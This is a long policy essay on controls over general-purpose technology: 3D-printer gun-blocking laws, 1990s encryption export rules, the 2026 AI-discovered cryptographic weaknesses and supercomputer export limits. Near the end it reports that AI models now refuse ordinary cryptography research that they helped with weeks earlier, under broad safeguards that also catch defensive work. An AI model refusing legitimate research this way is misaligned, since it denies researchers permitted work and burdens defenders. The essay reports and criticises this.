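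A checker can still be right about nearly all the programs people use, as antivirus software tries to be. It can even catch every bad program if it is allowed to refuse some good ones. The simplest design refuses everything not on an approved list, so it doesn't need to analyze programs at all. The practical questions are how many mistakes people will tolerate and who controls the list.

The theorem is also irrelevant to rules about who may have a machine. An inspector can count the H100s in a data center without predicting what any program will do. Doctorow's argument therefore applies to proposals to alter consumer chips so they cannot train AI, but hardly at all to a license for a large cluster.

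### Phones and game consoles

Apple's iPhone uses an approved list. Apple adds a digital signature to each program it accepts, and the phone won't run programs without a valid one. Hackers have broken this lock on many versions of the phone, and since 2010 an exemption from section 1201 has allowed American owners to do the same. Most owners have never tried. They can get almost everything they want from Apple's store, and breaking the lock may mean giving up security updates.

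Game consoles have resisted copying better than Doctorow's account would suggest. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006, and nearly four years passed before owners could easily play copied games on it. The copy protection on Microsoft's Xbox One lasted about a decade. Manufacturers could also punish owners who modified their consoles. In 2009 Microsoft cut off a very large number of altered Xbox 360s from its online gaming service, which made copied games much less appealing to owners who wanted to play against friends.

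These locks work because the manufacturer stays in contact with the machine after selling it, most owners lose little by accepting them, and people who want to run their own software can buy an ordinary computer. A PlayStation's lock doesn't restrict a laptop, so a government that wanted to stop a program from running anywhere would have to lock laptops too, which is the step Doctorow warned about.

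His other warning, about who controls the lock, has proved accurate. In 2010 Sony issued an update that removed the option to run the Linux operating system on PlayStations people had already bought, partly for that reason. Owners who declined the update lost access to Sony's online service. In 2017 Apple removed apps that help users get around internet censorship from its Chinese store, because Chinese law required it. iPhone owners had no simple way to install them from elsewhere, since the phone would run only programs that Apple had signed.

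### Gun kits and gun files

In the same talk, Doctorow noted that designs for parts that make an AR-15 rifle fully automatic were already circulating, and predicted that 3D printing would raise "real grievances". A typical 3D printer follows a digital design to build objects from layers of melted plastic. It can make a pistol's frame, the part that American law treats as the gun, and the maker can usually buy the remaining parts without a background check. The finished weapon, known as a ghost gun, has no serial number, so police cannot trace it.

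In 2017 police reported recovering about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes. By 2023 the yearly figure was close to 27,500, according to Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers*. Many were built from kits of nearly finished parts, and the figures do not show how many were printed. American police request traces on roughly half a million guns a year, so privately made guns of all kinds were about one in twenty of those traced.

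The federal government dealt with the kits first. A 2022 ATF rule extended the legal definition of a firearm to kits and unfinished frames that a buyer can readily complete. Commercial sellers must now have a license, add serial numbers and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the Court read "weapon" as a word for things people make for a purpose, which can cover an unfinished object if its purpose is obvious. The Court left open whether some kits might fall outside the law. The Trump administration considered replacing the rule but decided in April 2026 to keep it, according to AmmoLand's critical report, *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026).

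AmmoLand describes one kit that a buyer could assemble in about 20 minutes with basic tools. The kit was sold commercially for the obvious purpose of making a gun, so the government could regulate it much like a finished one. A spool of plastic is not sold for that purpose, and the rule expressly excludes raw materials. People who can no longer buy a kit without a background check may therefore turn to printing.

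In 2018 New Jersey tried to control designs for 3D-printed guns by making it a crime to send the files to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's license. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator and for parts of other guns, sued. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a federal appeals court decision, held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive use, and that the company had not given enough detail to show that its files were anything more. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and in September the Court told New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026). The dispute over how far the Constitution protects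 source code began earlier, with encryption software.

Because of the law, Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license. But anyone who has already downloaded a file can pass it on, and the company has no control over the other copies. As with DeCSS, the state could restrain an identifiable publisher far more easily than it could remove the information from circulation.

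### The New York and California laws

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on May 27, 2026 as part of the state budget, adds a restriction on the printer itself. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a working group of experts must recommend standards for blocking technology within a year of convening, and the state then has nine months to write rules. One year after the rules appear, a companion section, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), will prohibit selling or delivering a printer without the technology. If each step takes the full time allowed, the prohibition will start around the middle of 2029. If the working group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until the group finds that it is.

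Besides hobby printers, the law covers any machine that carves an object according to a digital design, including the computer-controlled cutting machines that furniture makers and machine shops use. A buyer who has both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license can ask the attorney general for permission to buy an unrestricted machine, but a furniture maker without those licenses cannot.

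California's AB 2047 became weaker in the legislature. The June version, examined in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would have limited sales to printers on a state list. An earlier text also set a firm starting date of December 1, 2029 and made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. The final law contains none of these provisions.

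California's AB 2047 became law on September 26, 2026, but its sales ban depends on a standard that does not yet exist. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International, a private organization that writes technical standards for industry, has published a standard for blocking technology. If the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has up to 24 months to publish its own requirements, and the ban begins a year later. A standard published in July 2027 might lead to a ban only in 2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban will probably never start.

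The law exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and the department may add other exceptions. People can keep the printers they have. Morales (2026) reported in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that existing machines are exempt, although the text of the sales ban has no explicit exception for reselling them.

Stevenson (2026) predicts in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that ASTM will never issue the standard, because reliable detection is impossible, and that the law is therefore "effectively neutered". He may be right about the outcome, but his reason doesn't guarantee it, because ASTM could publish a standard for imperfect detection and the law does not say how well the technology must work to count as feasible.

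### How a printer would recognize a gun part

A designer usually saves a shape as a mesh of small triangles. A program called a slicer then cuts the shape into layers and converts them into a long list of movements for the printer's nozzle. Earlier versions of AB 2047 described two places to put a check. The slicer could examine the shape, but then the printer would have to reject instructions from any other slicer. Or the printer's built-in software could work out what shape the movements would produce and examine that.

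A print job is normally a plain list of movements, without the loops and conditions of a full program, so Rice's theorem doesn't stop a computer from working out exactly what shape it will make. Blocking gun parts is still hard because the same shape can have more than one use.

The software would compare each new shape with a library of known gun parts. One method is to reduce every shape to a set of measurements, such as its dimensions, its volume and the positions of its holes. The software then calculates how much the new shape's measurements differ from those of each part in the library, and refuses the job if any part's difference falls below a threshold. New York's law allows the state to build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized. Lieb quotes Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops this technology, as saying that geometric search is mature and ready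 for the task. Physna presumably hopes to sell it, but searching for similar shapes is an established technique.

Choosing the threshold is the hard part. If it is very low, the software catches only near-exact copies, and a designer can get a part through by changing it slightly. If it is higher, the software also catches harmless objects. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Lieb that some pipes look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hanger can resemble a part that makes a rifle fully automatic. A plain bracket could also be caught if its holes were in the wrong places. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) asks how software could tell a gun barrel from a tube. Stevenson argues that if the software lets through hand drills, which are shaped rather like pistols, gun designers will make their guns look like drills.

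Many color photocopiers will not copy banknotes, because central banks print a special pattern on the notes that the copiers detect. This works fairly well because a counterfeiter needs a close copy, which has to include the pattern, and hardly any innocent document contains it. The method is harder to apply to 3D-printed guns, because their designers will not add a warning mark to their files, and a printed frame can vary a good deal in shape and still work.

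### About a thousand false alarms for each gun part

Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes, because so few print jobs are gun parts. Suppose one job in 100,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 99 percent of gun parts but wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has published reliable figures for a system in general use.

Among ten million jobs there would be 100 gun parts, and the software would catch 99 of them. It would also block 1 percent of the other 9,999,900 jobs, or about 100,000. That is about 1,000 harmless jobs for each gun part. In general, if p is the share of jobs that are gun parts, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the number of harmless jobs blocked for each gun part caught is

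(1 − p) × f / (p × d)

The result depends heavily on p and f. If gun parts were ten times as common, the ratio would fall to about 100. At the original p, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about one in 100,000 for gun parts to make up half of the blocked jobs.

The two laws require the printer to refuse a flagged job, and their definitions of blocking technology don't include reporting the user. A thousand false alarms for each correct block would be intolerable if every blocked job led to a police visit. As it is, a hobbyist who prints 200 objects a year would lose about two of them to false alarms, which is annoying but bearable. But the errors would not be spread evenly. A small business that makes pipe fittings might find that its printer rejected the same product every time, and neither definition includes a way for the owner to override the software.

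### Who would be stopped

Supporters do not need the software to be perfect. Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes the law as a bet that most would-be gunmakers will give up if the easy way is closed. Evidence on gun laws offers some support, since they seem to work best on people who make little effort to evade them. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, told ABC7 New York that the law "could be a complete game changer" (*New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026). Seventeen states already ban printed guns or require serial numbers on them, and printers that block gun designs would make those laws harder to ignore.

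Supporters worry about teenagers, among others. *Leading the Way*, by the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety, describes 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers found in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. A built-in block might have stopped his first attempt, but someone willing to make 27 guns would probably also have been willing to spend an evening looking for a way around it.

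People could get around New York's 3D printer law in several ways. The law does not cover printers that people already own, and Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the world has more than three million 3D printers, up from an estimated 30,000 in 2012. A buyer could also drive to another state, or build a printer from motors and a circuit board and install free control software. Decker's association supports the New York and California legislation, but he said "it's not going to work" and called it "more of a political statement than anything else".

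The detector would also help people evade it. When the printer refuses a job, the user learns this at once and can alter the shape and try again. If each altered version had an independent 1 percent chance of passing, someone who tried 100 versions would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. That person could then post the file online, so nobody else would have to repeat the work. Doctorow described the same pattern in the cracking of copy-protected floppy disks. The state could add the new file to its library, but printers would need regular updates, and an owner could avoid these by keeping the printer offline.

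Blocking would therefore probably stop some impulsive or unskilled people and very few committed ones. How much harm that prevents depends on how many of the 27,500 guns were made with printers and how many of their makers would have given up, and the published figures don't include either number. The law would have more effect after ten years than in its first year, because compliant machines would gradually replace older printers as they wore out.

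### What the owner would lose

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes both laws. It argues that people nearly always commit gun violence with commercially made guns, so the mandate would burden every printer owner to address a small part of the problem. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) calls gun printing "rare, impractical, and already outlawed". The claim that it is rare is harder to defend as recoveries rise, but without a separate count of printed guns, nobody can disprove it.

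Its objection about privacy is more convincing. To block gun parts, the software has to examine every object anyone prints, including unreleased products and medical devices. If the printer does this itself, the designs can stay in the building. But a demanding search of a large library would be easier to run on a company's servers, and every design would then have to be sent there. Mir raised this risk with Lieb. Neither law requires the check to run on the owner's machine.

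EFF also expects manufacturers to use the mandate to lock in their customers. A printer that accepts instructions only from its maker's slicer would satisfy one of the designs in the earlier California texts and let the maker shut out competing software. Many hobbyists now use free slicers that volunteers maintain, and these programs have no company to certify them. According to ABC7, New York developed its law in partnership with printer manufacturers, so some of them apparently do not see it as a threat.

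New York also made it a crime to share gun files. After protests, legislators reduced the charge from a felony to a misdemeanor and protected people who reasonably believe the recipient will not print the gun illegally. EFF points out that this protection clearly covers someone who sends a file but may not cover someone who has it and intends to send it. A journalist or researcher might therefore break the law before sharing anything. Legislators also dropped a rule that would have required buyers to pick up every printer in person, which would have been especially hard on rural customers.

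The largest worry is that the same software could later be used to block other objects. Barros Farrar notes that nobody currently plans to extend blocking beyond guns. But new shapes can be added to a library of forbidden ones, and she mentions spare parts and characters that companies own, as well as the whistles that protesters printed for demonstrations against immigration raids. Adding a whistle would require no new technology, and the printer's owner might find out only when a print job failed.

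## Cryptography: restricting knowledge and software

Until the end of 1996, American export law listed strong encryption software as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want foreigners to have encryption it could not break. Americans could use any encryption at home, but anyone who sent strong encryption software abroad without a license risked up to ten years in prison.

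In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed on an exception that let companies quickly get permission to export mass-market programs with keys no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore produced a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for almost everyone else.

### What each bit adds

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. Someone without the key can try the values one by one, and on average will find the right one halfway through. Each added bit doubles the number of values to try, so finding a 128-bit key this way takes 2^(128 − 40) = 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, times as much work as finding a 40-bit key.

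| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a trillion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | About a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | About 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^19 years |

Computers in the 1990s were much slower than this, but 40-bit keys were weak even then. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to a message encrypted by Netscape's export version in eight days, mostly using about 120 ordinary workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, solved a 40-bit challenge in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations.

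Faster computers erode a limit on key length at a predictable rate. Each time computers double in speed, an attacker can break a key one bit longer in the same time. If speed doubles every 18 months, a 56-bit key would stay secure 24 years longer than a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key 132 years longer. By 1997, students could read messages encrypted under the limit that the NSA had relied on in 1992 to read foreign messages.

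The calculation covers only attackers who try every key. A flaw in the mathematics can provide a shortcut, however long the key is.

### PGP

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. He hurried to release it because a Senate bill urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read people's messages. An acquaintance posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries. Volunteers in New Zealand and Europe did much of the work on the next major version, which used a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland.

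The Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, on suspicion of exporting a munition. PGP continued to spread throughout the investigation, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a textbook with the source code of several ciphers printed in it, but not a floppy disk with the same code. PGP's supporters took advantage of this in 1997 by shipping the source code of a new version to Europe as printed books, which volunteers there scanned to rebuild the program.

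### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration tried another approach, a telephone chip called Clipper, designed by the NSA, that encrypted calls with an 80-bit key but gave the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves, recover the call's key and decrypt the call.

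Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this in 1994. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the block's contents, so one random block in 65,536 would pass. Finding such a block took about 40 minutes on the hardware Blaze tested. The two callers could then talk normally, but the police would recover a useless key.

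Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but Clipper would probably have failed anyway. People did not have to use it, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls American police could decrypt. Hardly anyone outside the government bought one, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

### Source code in court

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the form in which programmers write and read programs, is speech, and that the government cannot make people ask permission before they speak. A district judge agreed with him.

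In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld her decision in *Bernstein v. United States* by two votes to one. The ruling is famous but has no binding force, because the court withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that code also makes computers do things, and that national security might justify restricting it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional. Both plaintiffs wanted to publish programs, so neither case settled whether people have a right to run them, which some recent AI laws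 provide.

The government relaxed its rules in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover the keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition. The same year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 2000 new rules let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. People could post public source code after notifying the government.

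### What the controls delayed

The controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners who looked for it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, and found strong ciphers in at least 167 of them. Anyone with an internet connection could download PGP.

Few people used PGP, though. In an experiment Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar published in 1999, most of the twelve participants could not sign and encrypt a message with it in 90 minutes. The great majority of people relied on the encryption in their browser or office software, which the export rules controlled. Many Americans also got Netscape's weak version, because they had to show that they were entitled to the strong one. Lotus sold an office program abroad with 64-bit keys but included 24 bits of each key in a form the NSA could read, so the agency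 had to search for only the remaining 40.

The controls therefore limited the encryption strength of ordinary commercial products for most of the 1990s. Like gun permits, they had the most effect on people who made no effort to get around them. The claim that the controls were futile is right about PGP but not about commercial products such as Netscape's. Outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was worthwhile, because how much the NSA learned as a result is still secret.

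### FREAK and Logjam

The weak encryption outlasted the rules. Software makers had built export modes into their products, and many never took them out.

RSA, a common method of exchanging keys, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Factoring is much faster than trying every possibility, so RSA needs longer keys than the ciphers in the table. The export rules had limited RSA keys to 512 bits. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which worked as follows:

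1. A browser asked a website for strong encryption.
2. An attacker who controlled part of the connection changed the request to ask for the export mode.
3. A website that still supported this mode replied with a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not asked for it.
5. The attacker factored the key with about $100 worth of rented computing and could then read or alter the traffic.

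Many websites kept using the same weak key for a long time, so an attacker could factor it once and attack many visitors. About a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted still supported the export mode, including the NSA's public site. The browsers on iPhones and many Android phones had the bug.

Two months later, researchers described a related flaw, Logjam, which affected Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. The fault was in the design of the protocol, so an attack required no bug in the browser. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and most of these used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

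Nobody has shown that criminals used either flaw widely, and companies soon released fixes. The companies share the blame, since they could have removed the export modes in 2000. But those modes existed only because of the export rules, which were meant to weaken foreigners' encryption and ended up endangering Americans 15 years after the government dropped them. The rules did create a new danger, as the backfire claim holds, but it is harder to show that this danger outweighed the intelligence the NSA gained.

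### The discoveries of 2026

By 2026 the American government wanted people to adopt stronger encryption as quickly as possible, and it was concerned about research into breaking the encryption they already had.

AI companies had published some of this research. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. On November 30 the company published results on lattices, the mathematics behind several new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. None of these results threatened systems in use. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's leading prize, for her work on the foundations of cryptography,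 said the lattice attack would need a quantum computer "of astronomical proportions" (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

Other results stayed private. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2 the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The three bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier.

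In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Reports differ on whether Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused work. Reuters reported that they had, according to Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, but VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether all the companies had. The NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look at new findings. On December 8 the agency denied that it wanted to slow technological progress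 and said it was protecting the companies' research from foreign spies. Its legal authority to impose restrictions is unclear, as Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) points out.

### Published and unpublished results

To recall PGP, the government would have had to find every copy in every country and persuade or force each owner to delete it. Only a few people know an unpublished attack, so the government needs only their cooperation to withhold it. They work for companies and agencies the government can easily find, and many presumably agree that publication would be dangerous.

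Secrecy does not stop someone else from making the same discovery. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented what is now called RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret, and three researchers at MIT invented it independently in 1977. By 1974 IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and made it public around 1990.

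The findings of 2026 may not stay secret as long. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately within months of each other, and other companies are building similar tools. Neither company has said whether they found the same weaknesses, but if they did, a third could probably find them too.

The amount of computing required might slow others down. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the unfinished work has a chokepoint, because only an organization with a very capable model and many AI chips could complete it. That chokepoint would disappear once someone published the method, unless the attack itself also took a great deal of computing.

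Even a few years of secrecy can be useful, because organizations can replace the weak encryption in the meantime. Suppose that some data must stay secret for x years, that replacing the encryption takes y years, and that attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years. Attackers can record messages now and decrypt them later, which the NSA says adversaries are already preparing to do. Some messages will therefore become readable too early if

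x + y > z

Withholding an attack increases z, and replacing the encryption faster reduces y. If x is 10, y is 4 and z is 8, a message sent just before the replacement must stay secret until year 14, but attackers can read it in year 8. Withholding the attack for two more years would only delay this to year 10, which is still too early. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, whereas a presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for important systems.

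The government also has to warn people without telling attackers where to look. It named no broken algorithms, but the NSA published a list of encryption methods that operators of classified networks should remove. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, used the list to infer what the companies might have found. He suspected an attack that would work without a quantum computer on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The New York Times named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern on December 7. Nobody has published the attack, but anyone trying to rediscover it now has a good idea of where to start.

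Saying so little also causes problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports online rumors that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, worries that frightened organizations will rush upgrades and knock important systems offline.

### Slowing the research

A pause goes further than secrecy because it keeps researchers from making discoveries at all. Goldwasser wants companies to disclose dangerous findings carefully, with time for repairs, but she opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Fortune disclosed with her essay that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement. In *The Government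 Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) also argues that restrictions could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

Their argument shows that a pause would not keep an attack from adversaries forever, but the delay might still be long enough to replace the vulnerable encryption. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work, and China could not steal an attack the companies had not developed. The case for a pause is therefore strongest once researchers know that a system must be replaced, because turning a known weakness into a working attack would then help attackers more than defenders.

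The case for restricting codebreaking research is much weaker when the research tests post-quantum methods meant to replace current encryption. The attack on HAWK weakened one such method before any system in use depended on it, when finding a flaw is least disruptive. A ban on all codebreaking research would have prevented that discovery.

Anthropic's new safeguards do not make this distinction. Its policy now prohibits using its models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, and the safeguards cover attacks on post-quantum replacements as well as on today's standards. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs 2026) reports that the company expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models. But cryptographers are a tiny share of its customers, and if one session in 10,000 were cryptography research, the safeguards could affect up to 60 percent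 of those sessions. Anthropic admits that they may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and parts of number theory.

Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, writes that AI models now refuse to help his colleagues with ordinary research that they would have helped with weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while startups and independent researchers get none. A foreign intelligence agency with its own models would be unaffected. If he is right, the restrictions will mostly burden defenders, as copy protection mostly burdened paying customers.

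Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested on December 8 that governments might reserve some dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories. This resembles the control by "trusted authorities" that George Hotz objected to. Here the authority would have a conflict of interest, because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks other people's encryption. If it saw every new attack first, it could have the weakness repaired or keep it secret and use it for spying. The government has a formal procedure for choosing between these, but Soghoian considers it biased.

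## Export limits on fast computers before the AI boom

While the American government was restricting encryption software, it also restricted exports of fast computers, which could help a hostile country break codes or design nuclear weapons. These rules are the nearest precedent for controls on AI chips because they applied to general-purpose computers according to their speed.

In 1949 the United States and its allies formed CoCom, a committee that agreed on goods its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, exporters needed approval for nearly every computer they sent to a communist country. By then factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and nobody could keep track of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on machines such as IBM's PC-XT.

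Supercomputers were easier to control because the United States and Japan made nearly all of them. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales, at first using a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit on speed.

### Rating a computer by its speed

The limit used a unit called MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters multiplied a processor's peak calculation rate by 1/3 + w/96, where w was the length in bits of the numbers it handled. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. Exporters could work out the rating without running a program, but the rating left out how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by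 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy almost any computer, while countries in tier 4, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost none. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included some 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. The table follows *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

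| Date of rule or announcement | Exporters needed a license above | Where the limit applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | The general definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The general definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
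| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

The export limit rose almost a thousandfold in about ten years. In January 2001 President Clinton said he would rather end the controls, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new unit, the weighted teraflop, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

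### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer popular with designers, on August 31, 1999. The 450 MHz model was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie. Ratings rose roughly in proportion to a processor's clock speed, so the 400 MHz model would have been rated at about 2,470.

The 1997 law applied to computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that the G4 counted as a supercomputer and that Apple would have to lobby the president before shipping it to China, Pakistan and many other countries. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* recalls an Apple advertisement in which the narrator said the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon and called Pentium PCs "harmless".

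The rules that McLoughlin and Fergusson set out were milder than the ban described in later accounts, such as Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and four departments then had ten days to object. If none did, a machine as slow as the G4 could go to a civilian buyer without a license, though a military buyer still needed one. The procedure was still absurd for a product that people bought in shops, especially as the law also required American officials to check on every such computer after delivery.

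In July 1999, a month before the G4 went on sale, President Clinton told Congress that he would raise the notification limit to 6,500 MTOPS. But the law required him to wait six months, so the G4 remained above the limit until early 2000.

Japan had a similar episode a few months later. Sony launched the PlayStation 2 game console there on March 4, 2000, and sold 1.4 million in the first month. The trade ministry put the console and its memory card under export control because they contained components usable in missile guidance. The ministry had become more cautious after South Korea found Japanese civilian radar equipment in a sunken North Korean submarine.

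Exporters needed a permit for any shipment of PlayStation 2 consoles worth more than 50,000 yen. Each console cost 39,800 yen, so a shipment of two required a permit. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* correctly put the limit at one console, but Chang (2000), in *Sony*, put it at two. A traveler who took a second console abroad without permission risked up to five years in prison. Sony already had permission to export to the United States and Europe, and described the controls as extra paperwork.

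Neither rule did much damage to the company it affected, but both show how a limit meant for specialized military equipment can cover a consumer product within a few years without anyone intending it.

### The Stanford test

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics*, a study for the American government by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995). They argued that export controls on computers rest on three premises: that some important military problems require a fast computer, that some country of concern has the skills to work on those problems, and that governments can keep the computer from that country.

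The first and third premises give a test with two numbers. U is the speed of the fastest computer that is too common to control. A is the speed of the slowest computer that can do an important military job that machines at U can't. A control makes sense only while U is less than A, and the limit should lie between them. A limit below U burdens sellers without stopping anyone, and a limit above A allows the export of some computers that can do the military job.

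Goodman and colleagues put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They considered each kind of machine's sales, size and price, whether resellers handled it, and whether owners could upgrade it without the manufacturer's help. They also allowed up to two years for a new product to spread. To estimate A, they asked people in American military programs for the minimum computer performance they would need. One group of research and weapons-design tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks, such as detailed weather forecasting and defense against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. This left a narrow gap between U and A, and the government set its civilian limit at the top of it.

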